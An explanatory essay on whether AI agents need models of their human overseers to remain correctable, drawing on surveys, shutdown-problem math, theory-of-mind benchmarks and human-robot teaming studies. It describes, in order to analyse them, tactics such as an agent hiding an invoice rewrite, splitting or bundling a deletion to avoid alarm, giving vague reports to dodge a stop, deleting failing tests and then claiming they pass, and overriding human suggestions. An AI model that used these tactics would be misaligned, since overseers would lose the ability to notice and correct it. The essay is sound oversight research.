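# Do AI agents need models of their human overseers to remain correctable collaborators?

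## What it means for an agent to model its overseer and to be correctable

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to edit files, run commands, fill in web forms or send messages, usually over many steps and without a person directing each one. Its overseer is the person who supervises it and may approve its actions, stop it, redirect it or retrain it. Its overseer model is whatever it represents about that person, from what they want to how busy they are. The model can be explicit, like a stored note that the overseer dislikes large changes, or implicit in habits produced by training. An agent is correctable, or "corrigible" in the technical literature, if its overseer can notice a problem and the agent then accepts the correction, carries it out, and does not steer the overseer's decision whether to correct. Researchers disagree about whether an overseer model makes an agent more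 or less correctable.

Suppose a developer at a small company asks a coding agent to move the billing records to a new database. She is the only reviewer, and during the hour or so the job takes, she also sits in a meeting and reads two colleagues' code. At minute 10 she skims the agent's plan and approves it. At minute 25 the agent finds that some old invoices do not fit the new format, and it rewrites them. At minute 40 it asks for permission to delete the old table, when she is still in the meeting and does not know that it rewrote the invoices.

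The case is invented, but its elements are common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Respondents stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). About 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. Yet 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code. These are self-reports from volunteers and a paid panel, so the percentages describe that group, not developers in general. As for the hour in the example, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports from logs that the median stretch of work by its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted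 around 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

### What an overseer model can contain

An overseer model has several layers, and an agent can have some without the others. For each layer, the table shows what it contains in the billing case, one use that would help the developer correct the agent, and one that would hinder her.

| Layer | What the agent represents | Helpful use | Harmful use |
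|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intentions | She wants the records moved and no customer's bill changed | Stop at minute 25 and ask about the invoices | Describe the rewrite as something she wanted |
| Knowledge and beliefs | She has read the plan and does not know about the rewrite | Put the rewrite at the top of the deletion request | Leave it out |
| Workload and attention | She is in a meeting until minute 45 | Hold the request for five minutes | Send it during the meeting |
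| Trust | She has approved the last thirty requests unread | Ask her to open this one | Bundle the deletion with routine requests |
| Likely interventions | She usually steps in when an agent touches production data | Pause before that point | Split the deletion into steps too small to alarm her |

The information in each row is the same however the agent uses it, so people can agree on what an overseer model contains and still disagree about whether an agent should have one.

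Goals are hard to read from instructions alone, because people often do not know what they want until they see something else. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. Participants who asked it to buy toothpaste, for example, might name a brand only after watching it head for the wrong one. The same study gives the interventions layer a precise form. At each step *t* a model estimates the probability that the user will step in, given the current page, the action the agent proposes and everything that has happened so far:

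p(user intervenes at *t* | page, proposed action, history)

This formula has no term for what the user believes or wants. A model can learn it from logs of past interventions, so an agent may predict when its overseer will act without modeling the overseer's reasons.

For the workload layer, it is unclear how much modelling an agent needs. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of the 21 experienced users surveyed preferred check-ins at key milestones. An agent could provide these on a fixed schedule without modelling anyone's attention. But Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they grant, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. A rule that treats every reviewer alike would therefore miss most of the variation that these two factors explain, though neither explains the remaining 70%.

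The developer also has a model of the agent: what it is doing now, how reliable it is, and where it tends to fail. She relies heavily on this model to correct the agent, since she cannot object to a rewrite she doesn't know happened. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers and then read public discussions on Reddit. They list maintaining an understanding of the agent's work among the main demands of supervision. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, argue for studying the two models together, as "mutual theory of mind", because each side adapts to the other. The trust layer connects the two models because it is the agent's estimate of how the developer sees it.

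### Four parts of being correctable

Correctability is easier to measure in parts.

- The overseer can notice the problem. An experimenter can plant a fault, such as the rewritten invoices, and count how many reviewers find it and how quickly.
- The agent accepts the correction. Here the test is to send a stop or a change of plan at an unannounced moment and log what the agent does next.
- The agent carries the correction out well. "Leave the invoices alone" also means restoring the ones it has already rewritten, and a look at the database will settle whether it did.
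- The agent does not steer the decision. One group of reviewers can get the agent's own report and another a full neutral record of the same events; if the first group steps in less often, the report is either leaving something out or dressing it up.

An agent can do well on one part of correctability and badly on another. For example, a system that halts as soon as anyone tells it to would do well at accepting correction, but if its reports never contain a reason to halt it, overseers couldn't use them to tell when they should.

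The four parts overlap with the four minimum criteria in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). A corrigible system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems. Acceptance and execution correspond to tolerating and assisting, and the ban on steering corresponds to the ban on manipulation. The last criterion adds that correctability must last, which the four parts don't require. If the coding agent hands the invoices to a helper agent, a stop must reach the helper too. Noticing has no full counterpart among the criteria. Honesty and reports of broken safeguards help with it, but the criteria are all duties of the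 system, and noticing also depends on the developer.

Soares and colleagues also worked through a miniature version, the shutdown problem, and its arithmetic shows where an overseer model enters. The agent acts, the programmers press a stop button or don't, and the agent acts again. It maximises a utility function that gives the finished task one value and being stopped another. Suppose a vague report would make the developer less likely to stop the agent than a plain one would. Then the agent does better with the vague report whenever

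δ × (v − c) > p × χ

where δ is the rise in the chance that she lets it continue, v is the value of the task after a vague report, c is the value of being stopped, p is the chance that she lets it continue after a plain report, and χ is what vagueness costs the task. Say a plain report leaves her as likely to stop the agent as not (p = 0.5), a vague one raises the chance of continuing to 0.8 (δ = 0.3), the task is worth 10, vagueness costs 1 (so v = 9), and being stopped is worth 2. The left side is 2.1 and the right side 0.5, so the vague report wins. Raise c above about 7.3 and the plain report wins. Raise it too far and the agent has an incentive to get itself stopped, if necessary by doing something alarming.

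The quantity δ is a prediction about the overseer, so an agent that does not represent how its reports affect her decision cannot calculate it. This is the central argument for keeping people out of an AI's model. However, the theorem concerns idealised agents that maximise a stated utility function, and language-model agents do not obviously fit that description. Soares and colleagues also warn that an action can lower the chance of a stop without being manipulative. For example, an agent that takes extra care to keep its helper stoppable may reassure the developer and so make a stop less likely.

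Later papers disagree about whether an agent may encourage its own shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the rule that an agent must have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule because an agent may do well to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The billing case supports dropping it. An agent that reports at minute 26, "I may have damaged customer records, please stop me and check", has made an intervention more likely and has done nothing wrong.

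### Manipulation and over-trust

If raising or lowering the odds is not itself the offence, something else has to separate steering from informing. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort existing definitions of manipulation along four axes:

- Incentive: influencing the person would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system's behaviour looks like the product of reasoning or planning about how that influence serves an objective. This involves no claim about consciousness.
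- Covertness: the person does not know how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence, a comparison that requires a contested guess about what would have happened instead.

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition of manipulation, but they think it probably has to be covert. If a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when the person assents and coercion when the person does not. They treat deception, which is trying to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false, as a special case of manipulation, because true statements can manipulate too. For example, an agent that has deleted the failing tests can truthfully report that "all tests pass." *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation more narrowly, as an AI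 system covertly steering a user toward a goal hidden from that user. The broader sense is more useful for oversight, because a developer can know the agent's goal, such as finishing a migration, and still be manipulated. In this sense, manipulation is covert influence on someone's beliefs or choices that bypasses their own judgement, whether or not the goal is secret.

Over-trust means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. It can arise without manipulation, for example when an honest agent has a long run of good work. Repetition can also cause it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

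Approving requests without reading them is weak evidence of over-trust on its own, because a reviewer may be right to skim requests from a reliable agent. Logs from Claude Code give mixed evidence. New users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, but interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The survey by Wu and colleagues is more worrying, because developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review and showed no sign of adding safeguards to compensate.

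### How well language models read minds

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what someone else knows, believes or intends and to act on that inference. An agent needs it for the beliefs layer. In the classic test, a character leaves the room, someone moves an object, and the subject must say where the character will look for it. Language models have done well on such questions for some time, but acting on the answer is harder. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) discusses this as the gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

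*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured the gap between identifying characters' mental states and using them to predict behavior in three fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted what the characters would do only 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%, which suggests that much of the failure came from not using what it had already worked out.

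*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reports the test closest to an agent's situation, a text game played by 28 models. The model reads about players entering and leaving a room while objects move between containers, then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. It can pass, or give up half a point to tell a player something or ask a player something. A correct answer earns the answerer's team a point. The model therefore wastes half a point if it tells a teammate what they already know, and its team misses out on a point if it leaves the teammate with an outdated belief. The coding agent faces much the same choice each time it decides whether to interrupt its overseer.

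When they had to act without first reasoning in writing, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. More recent models matched the human players on tasks about what others know, though the human group was only ten people from AI alignment Slack channels. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognising that *it* might have missed something. A coding agent with this weakness would assume that the database is as it left it, even if the developer had changed a table in the meantime. With written reasoning, the best models scored close to perfect on every task.

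Ackerman also lengthened the scenarios. For models answering without written reasoning, adding events that changed nobody's beliefs had small and inconsistent effects, but adding changes in who knew or believed what lowered accuracy, as if the models had a limited working memory for other minds. Models that reasoned in writing showed a similar effect from these added changes. An hour of work with a reviewer who keeps checking in and leaving consists largely of such changes. A written list of what the reviewer has and has not seen might help a good deal, because average accuracy on telling true from false beliefs rose from 64.3% to 97.4% when Ackerman listed each player's knowledge outright.

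Models can also induce beliefs in others. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had six models move characters and objects between rooms to give the characters specified beliefs, true or false. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks and was the only model to outperform a group of 40 people. Every model found true beliefs easier to induce than false ones, which require keeping something out of a character's sight. That is mildly reassuring, but a reviewer who is in a meeting already sees almost nothing an agent does. In Ackerman's game, models that reasoned in writing told opponents useful lies, though the newest versions did so less often than their predecessors. The rules permitted lying, so this is evidence of ability but only weak evidence of how the same models treat an overseer.

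There are reasons for caution about all these scores. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, often predicted actions that did not fit its own inferences about mental states. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) asked models to track two teammates' beliefs from transcripts of a search task, and the models made errors involving spatial reasoning and hesitant speech. Some belief changes were missing from the transcripts because a teammate saw something and did not mention it. A coding agent has the same limitation, since it sees what the developer types but not what she reads. Recent models can evidently form and use beliefs about beliefs in short, tidy scenarios, but that does not establish that they can do so for an hour with a real reviewer, or that researchers can find those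 beliefs by probing a model's internals.

### Three questions and four positions

Whether agents need overseer models is really three questions. An overseer model is *necessary* if no agent without one can do well on all four parts of correctability. It is *helpful* if adding one improves any of them, and *harmful* if adding one makes any of them worse. It could easily be both helpful and harmful, for example by making problems easier to notice and the agent better at steering. Four positions recur in the literature:

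- Research on human teams holds that good teammates keep a shared mental model, an overlapping understanding of the task and of who will do what and when, and that an agent without its half of it will interrupt at the wrong times and miss what its overseer needs.
- The theory of deference holds that an agent has reason to accept correction only if it is uncertain of its own aims and treats the overseer's intervention as information about them, the result that *The Oversight Game* (2025) attributes to a formal model called the off-switch game.
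- Advocates of keeping people out of an AI's model hold that an agent should represent as little as possible about its overseer, because it cannot plan to influence a decision that it cannot predict.
- Researchers who study the interaction itself, Yin and colleagues among them, hold that the agent's insight into the overseer matters less than the overseer's understanding of the agent and the way the two adapt to each other.

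## The view that good teammates model one another

The case for overseer models starts with research on human teams. Cannon-Bowers and Salas, psychologists who worked with military teams, noticed that expert teams "can often coordinate their behavior without the need to communicate". In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) credit them with bringing the mental model, until then an idea about how people understand machines, into the study of teams. An operator with a good mental model of a pump can say what it is for, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. On this view, teammates who understand one another in this way need to talk less.

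In 1993, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse set out what such a model covers. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, summarise it as knowledge of the task (goals, procedures, equipment, constraints and likely actions) and of the team (roles, norms, expertise and capabilities). In the billing example, task knowledge includes the fact that no customer's bill may change, and team knowledge includes the fact that the developer expects to hear about changes to production data before they happen. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, explain how teams use this fairly lasting knowledge to understand their current situation. An agent would need to know both that the developer reviews production changes, which is lasting knowledge, and that she is in a meeting until minute 45, which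 is part of the current situation.

The argument for giving an AI agent a model of its overseer starts with human teams. People who depend on each other have to predict each other, and talking takes time and attention. Lim and Klein (2006) explain that theorists therefore expect similar mental models to help when work is urgent and there is little opportunity for discussion. An overseer with three other jobs rarely has time for discussion. An agent that knows what she wants and what she has not seen could interrupt her less and would need less explanation when she corrects it.

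The view's weak point is its assumption that a good teammate is also correctable. A team succeeds when it finishes the task, but an overseer sometimes needs to stop the agent from finishing it. Most team studies had no reason to distinguish good teamwork from correctability.

### What studies of human teams found

Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions on a flight-combat simulator. Each student separately compared concepts two at a time, an algorithm turned the answers into a network, and the researchers measured how closely teammates' networks agreed. Pairs that agreed more, whether about the task or about the team, went on to work together better and perform better. The link with performance ran entirely through teamwork, since agreement predicted nothing further once the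 analysis accounted for how well a pair worked together. If the same holds for agents, an agent's model of its developer will help her only if it changes what the agent reports or when.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 such studies, covering 3,738 groups. The table shows their main correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect link.

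| What the team members had | Link with teamwork behaviour | Link with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Any form of team cognition | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Similar or accurate mental models | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Different knowledge, plus awareness of who knows what | 0.62 | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the differences in performance between teams. Some of that overlaps with what cohesion and teamwork behaviour explain. Those two together explained 11.6% of the differences, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. That is a respectable contribution, though most of the differences come from other factors.

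The bottom row is the most relevant to oversight, because a developer delegates work so that she need not know everything the agent knows. She still needs some record from the agent of which facts only it has, and at minute 25 the rewriting of the invoices became such a fact. However, the ranking of the two lower rows is uncertain. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated the database and found that awareness of who knows what still had the stronger link with teamwork, but similar or accurate models now had the stronger link with performance.

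Correlations also don't show which way the influence runs, since people who work well together tend to come to see things alike. The influence may also be smaller than the overall correlations suggest. In the 2010 analysis, the link between teamwork and knowing who knows what was weaker in experiments (0.49) than in other studies (0.78). Team cognition also predicted objective measures of performance (0.31) less well than it predicted people's ratings of performance (0.44).

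*Conditioning team cognition*, a later meta-analysis, bears more directly on whether agents *need* overseer models. It found that team cognition matters most for performance when a team's composition, leadership, structure and technology offer few substitutes for it. Software development has many substitutes. For example, a rule that blocks deletions until a second person approves, or a log that lists every changed record, protects the billing data whether or not the agent knows anything about the developer. By analogy, an overseer model should be most useful where such controls are missing, which is also where a mistake in the model would do the most damage.

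Cross-training gives better evidence about cause and effect, because researchers can assign it at random. Its three forms are telling people about their teammates' jobs (positional clarification), letting them observe those jobs (positional modelling) and having them do those jobs themselves (positional rotation). *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning* (1996) assigned 80 male undergraduates to work with or without cross-training, under high or low workload. Cross-training improved teamwork, communication and performance, but the results did not support the researchers' prediction that its effect would depend on workload. This fits poorly with a theory that shared models are most useful when people are busy, although an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

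*The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues, 1998) again examined workload, this time with 40 three-person teams doing a simulated radar task, and found that rotation was effective. Neither result shows that cross-training works by giving people models of each other, because doing a teammate's job also teaches them more about the task. *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002) came closer to showing how cross-training works. In two experiments, with 45 and 49 teams, cross-training made members' models of how the team should interact more alike, and better coordination accounted for the link between those models and performance.

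Pryor's *Cross-training in virtual teams*, however, found that cross-training had no effect on team performance, possibly because it overloaded members with information or was too weak. It did affect members' knowledge of who knew what. A developer and a coding agent also work together only through a screen, so this null result may be more relevant to them than the results from the radar teams.

In the 2010 meta-analysis, team performance correlated about equally with the similarity of members' models (0.30) and with their accuracy (0.34). Robotics researchers cite Marks and colleagues as showing that teams with similar models do better than teams whose models are more accurate but less alike, but this advantage is not general. Even if it held for the billing team, similarity could weaken oversight. If the developer and the agent both wrongly believe that nothing else reads the old table,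 they will agree quickly, work smoothly and delete it. A reviewer is valuable partly because her understanding differs from the agent's, and training that removes the difference could make her less useful.

### Sending information before anyone asks

Team researchers distinguish explicit coordination, in which people ask for what they need and others answer, from implicit coordination, in which people anticipate each other's needs and act without a request. In *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, Green (1994) explains that teams are expected to rely on explicit coordination while stress is low and shift to implicit coordination as it rises, which they can do only if they share a model of the situation.

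Green's thesis analyses a US Navy experiment that tried to teach this shift. Five-person teams worked in a simulated combat information centre, the room in a warship where the crew tracks aircraft and decides which are threats. They played one low-stress and one high-stress scenario, then received training, then played two more. The training taught members to monitor one another and to help whoever was overloaded. In some teams, the tactical action officer in charge also paused at intervals to tell the others how he saw the situation. They then needed to report only what differed from his account. Green concluded that the training improved performance but found no conclusive effect of stress level. The data came from six teams of students, two of them untrained controls, so they are weak evidence of how large the benefit is.

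Entin and Serfaty measured the shift to implicit coordination with an anticipation ratio, which compares how much information team members send with how much they request. A value above one means they send more than they request. According to Butchibabu (2016), they found in 1999 that as time pressure rose, teams that moved to implicit coordination finished tasks faster than teams that kept asking and answering questions. They also found that under heavy workload, more implicit coordination was associated with fewer errors.

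If the billing agent told the developer, unprompted, about the rewritten invoices at minute 26, it would be pushing information. Under pure explicit coordination, she would have to ask whether it had changed any data, and she has no reason to ask. Pushing information helps the overseer notice problems, which is the strongest point in favour of the team view.

Sending the developer everything would not help her, though, because a reviewer who receives two hundred messages an hour will stop reading them. The agent can instead report departures from the plan she approved at minute 10, which would serve as the action officer's account did in his briefing. For this, the agent needs a record of what she approved and a way to compare it with what it has done, but no estimate of her mood, trust or likely objections. A fairly simple model of the overseer might therefore provide much of the benefit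 that the Navy teams got from a detailed one.

When teammates report only surprises, they take silence to mean that all is well. That works among trained people who would speak up. But if an agent doesn't recognise that its rewrite departs from the plan, the developer will wrongly assume from its silence that all is well, and she will have less reason to check than if she had been asking questions all along.

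### How a robot learned its partner's role

Nikolaidis and Shah, then at MIT, turned cross-training into an algorithm for robots. An early version ran entirely in a virtual environment (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2012, *Human-Robot Interactive Planning using Cross-Training*), and a later one added a physical robot (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013, *Human-robot cross-training*). A person places screws in three positions and the robot drills them. People differ in how they like to do this simple task. Some place all three screws first, and others want each one drilled before they place the next.

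The robot's knowledge takes the form of a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a sequence of choices with uncertain results. It has four parts: the possible states of the workbench, the robot's possible actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a transition probability T(s, a, s′) that the bench will then move to state *s′*. In this task the bench is uncertain only because the person is. If the robot waits, the next state depends on where she puts a screw. So T is the robot's model of the human. The robot's own role is its policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. It picks the action with the highest value of

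R(s, a) + 0.9 × Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state, and 0.9 makes later rewards count slightly less. R encodes what the robot should do, and T encodes what the person will probably do in response.

Training alternates between two phases:

1. The robot starts with initial guesses for T and R and computes a policy from them.
2. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills according to that policy. The robot counts what the person did in each state and updates T.
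3. In the rotation phase, they swap roles. The person drills, and for each drilling action that she takes in a given state, the robot adds a fixed amount to R for that action in that state. Meanwhile the robot places screws by drawing its moves from T.
4. The robot computes a new policy from the new T and R, and the phases repeat.

When the robot plays the person's part, it draws its moves from T, its model of her, so she can watch that model in action. If it puts the first screw on the right and she always starts on the left, she can see the error.

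The update to T is simple counting. Suppose all three positions are empty and the robot waits. It begins with a count of one for each position, so it gives left, middle and right a probability of 1/3 each. Over three rounds the person starts on the left every time. The counts go from (1, 1, 1) to (4, 1, 1), and the probabilities become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The robot's uncertainty about her next move is the entropy of these probabilities:

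H = −Σ p log₂ p

H is 1.58 bits when the three chances are equal and 1.25 bits after the update. Nikolaidis and Shah average H over the states the task passes through, weighted by how often each occurs, and use the fall in this average to measure how far the robot's model has converged.

The starting counts act as imaginary past observations, and a designer who is more confident that the initial model fits a new person sets them higher. Higher counts make the robot slower to learn that a particular person is different. With starting counts of ten each, the same three rounds give (13, 10, 10), and the entropy falls only from 1.58 to 1.57 bits.

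### What the robot experiment measured

Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT, asked each how they preferred to do the task, and gave the robot a starting policy that clearly differed from that preference. One group cross-trained with a virtual robot. The other kept the screw-placing role throughout and marked each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, a common way of training robots from feedback. Everyone then did the task with the real robot.

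After training, participants marked the action they wanted the robot to take at each step. In the cross-trained group, 96% of these actions matched the robot's policy, compared with 75% in the reward group. Among the 28 participants who kept the same preference throughout, the robot's uncertainty about the person also fell further with cross-training.

To measure how smoothly the pairs worked, the researchers looked at the 20 participants who all planned to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one. The cross-trained people and their robot moved at the same time for 5.44 seconds on average, 71% longer than the 3.18 seconds in the reward group. They waited 7.19 seconds for the robot, against 10.17 in the reward group. Nikolaidis and Shah report this as a 41% drop in human idle time, but the two means imply a drop of 29%; 41% is how much longer the reward group waited. Cross-trained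 participants also agreed more strongly that they trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time (3.84 against 2.82 out of 5). That higher trust may have been warranted, since their robot did more of what they wanted.

These are good results for teamwork, and part of the experiment resembles correction, because the robot began with the wrong policy and the person had to change it. Showing the robot what to do worked better than grading it. A developer might conclude that editing one of the agent's changes herself will teach it more than a thumbs-down.

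But the experiment does not show that the model of the human produced the improvement. The reward group's robot learned with Sarsa(λ), which does not use T to choose actions, so the groups did differ in whether the robot modelled the person. But they also differed in whether the person demonstrated the robot's job or graded the robot's work, and in whether she had tried that job herself. The 96% match probably comes more from R, which the robot built from her demonstrations, than from T. The experiment had no third group that swapped roles while T stayed frozen at its starting values, which would have separated these explanations.

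It also had no hidden fault to find. The robot was trained to match each person's preference, the person knew what that preference was, and she could see every drilling action. Overseers run into problems when they want the wrong thing or can't see something the agent has done. In the billing case, the developer could cross-train with the agent for a week and still not learn about the invoices.

The measures of smoothness are also hard to interpret. Nikolaidis and Shah note that some people in the reward group waited because they were unsure what the robot would do next, and that some stood back while it moved. The experiment counts this waiting as idle time. That is reasonable for an assembly line, but a supervisor who stands back to watch a machine she doesn't fully understand is doing her job. Idle time could fall because people have less need to watch the robot or merely because they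 watch it less, and we can't tell which because the test didn't include a faulty robot.

### When the overseer surprises the agent

Nikolaidis and Shah suggest that entropy might also reveal changes in the operator's behaviour, or the operator's mistakes. Among cross-trained participants, the robot's final uncertainty differed significantly between people who kept their preference and people who switched. The journal version, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), develops this idea, proposing to assess human errors as they happen.

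In a factory this could prevent injuries, but in oversight it needs great care because a correction looks just like an operator's mistake. If the robot has counts (4, 1, 1) and the person puts the first screw in the middle on the next round, the counts become (4, 2, 1) and the entropy rises from 1.25 to 1.38 bits. The robot cannot tell from these numbers whether her hand slipped, she changed her mind, or she saw a crack in the left-hand position. Similarly, a developer who has approved thirty requests and suddenly types "stop" has done something very improbable according to any model fitted to her past behaviour. An agent that treated improbable instructions as probable errors would resist her just when she had noticed something wrong. Surprise is a useful signal for the agent to pause and ask, but carrying on regardless would be harmful.

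A robot can also fail to follow a change of mind even when it doesn't treat the change as an error. In his master's thesis, *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*, Nikolaidis (2014) reports that the policies learned in cross-training were not robust when people behaved differently after training. He then treated the person's preference as a hidden variable, which the robot infers from her actions and updates throughout the task. In tests on data from the earlier experiments, the new policies remained robust as people's behaviour departed further from the training data. This is a better template for an overseer model than a table of habits because it allows the overseer's preference to change, though only among the kinds of preference that appeared in training. A developer who decides halfway through that the whole migration is a bad idea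 may not fit any of them.

### Training for conditions that change

Cross-training also has a practical limit. The screw task had only 27 states, and swapping roles becomes impractical when the jobs are very different. A developer can't usefully take the role of a coding agent that reads ten thousand files a minute, for example. Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017), in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams*, used another method from human teams, in which everyone keeps their own role and the team practises variations of the task.

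The task was to put out fires in five houses, where wind spreads the fires and dryness makes houses burn down faster. Thirty-six people were randomly assigned to one of three kinds of training with a simulated robot. In the first, the pair practised under varied conditions while the robot stored what it learned about each variation, then used the most relevant parts when it met a new one. In the second, the pair practised the same variations, but the robot kept overwriting a single set of lessons. In the third, the pair repeated the basic task six times.

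Teams that had varied practice with a robot that kept a library of lessons did best overall. On two of three tests, they beat the teams whose robot overwrote its lessons. On one of the two tests with new wind and dryness, they also beat the teams that had only repeated the basic task, and they matched those teams on the basic conditions. Another 12 people trained in simulation and then worked with a physical robot, with no loss of performance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that a person cannot make up for a robot that learns badly. That counts against leaving all the adapting to the human, but the robot in this study improved by remembering different fires. Its model of its partner stayed crude. When it practised alone between sessions, it assumed a partner who would always choose the best action.

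The study's rule for handling human suggestions matters more for correctability than its test scores do. At each step one partner could suggest actions for both. When the person suggested an action for the robot, the robot compared its value with that of the action it would have chosen itself, and rejected the suggestion if

value of the robot's choice − value of the person's suggestion > ε

Suppose the robot estimates that its own choice is worth −100 and the person's suggestion −106. It rejects the suggestion if ε is 5 and accepts it if ε is 10. So ε sets how much worse than its own choice an instruction can look before the robot overrides it.

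Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried different settings with simulated partners. When the partner chose actions at random, teams did as well or better on 8 of 10 tasks if the robot had more control. When the partner was rational, it made little difference who led. They suggest that robots could adjust such thresholds to the relative expertise of robot and human. This is sensible for a team that wants to save houses but alarming for an overseer, because the robot would treat an accurate estimate that she is often wrong as a reason to ignore her. The robot's own estimate of the values may be wrong, and the rule includes no check for that.

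A designer can exempt stop commands from any such rule, so that the agent can obey them without a model of its overseer. A model could still help the agent decide what to tell the overseer before a stop command and work out what she wants done afterwards.

### Shared understanding with software agents

The robot studies involved one person, one robot and a few minutes of work. Software agents join projects that last for months, where people write down their goals and then change their minds. The Microsoft Research study by Lindley and colleagues follows three groups on such projects: a scientific team, a machine-learning research team, and the researchers' own team. It draws on earlier work on human-agent teams, according to which teammates should be able to see what the others are doing (observability), anticipate what they will do next (predictability) and influence what they do (directability).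 Directability is this tradition's closest concept to correctability, but it applies to all the partners without singling out one who has the final say.

The scientific team kept its notes, definitions and earlier work in a shared store that both people and agents could read. Before an analysis, the agent asked the team structured questions one at a time. Once, three members gave three different answers to the same question. An agent in that position has no single human intention to model, and the most useful thing it can do is point out the disagreement before it writes any code. The team settled such points in conversation but didn't record much of the reasoning in the store, so the agents had the team's conclusions without the reasons behind them.

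Seven people on the machine-learning team described how their understanding drifted apart between meetings while they all believed they were pursuing the same objective. Agents made this worse by increasing the team's output beyond what any one person could understand. The weak part of the shared model was the humans' understanding, so giving the agents a better model of the developers would not by itself have helped the developers understand what the agents had done. This is why some researchers argue that a team's understanding lies in its continuing interaction.

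The researchers' own team documented the most, giving its agents files of goals and specifications and transcripts of every meeting, 186 by the time of writing. The agents consulted the goals first, but the team often changed its thinking in meetings and drafts without updating them, so agents could work faithfully towards something people no longer wanted. More documentation may not solve this. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which giving agents context files raised costs and did not generally improve their success. They also cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, which found that language models do less than people to establish common ground in conversation and seem to presume it exists.

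These three cases are illustrations, and the researchers have not yet tested the framework they draw from them. Still, the cases show a failure that the screw task could not produce, in which the overseer model was right when the agent acquired it but has since gone out of date. Lindley and colleagues propose that agents store each goal or plan with its status, such as whether it is current and who has accepted it, and that teams rebuild their understanding at consequential moments. For the billing agent, the deletion at minute 40 is such a moment, because the developer approved the plan before the problem with the invoices came up. If the agent treats her approval as dating from minute 10 and asks whether it still stands, she has a chance to correct the plan as well as the deletion.

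## The view that an agent defers because it models the overseer

An agent that asks the developer whether she still approves also needs a reason to follow her answer. Research on teams does not provide one, because people who join a team usually already want it to succeed and are willing to listen to each other. The theory of deference is an attempt to derive that willingness from the agent's own uncertainty about what its overseer wants. If she reaches for the off switch, the agent learns that it was probably about to do something she doesn't want, so it has a reason to let her press it. On this view, an agent without a model of its overseer would have no reason to listen to her.

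### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal model of a person and a machine working towards a shared goal that only the person knows. It rests on three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, set out in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

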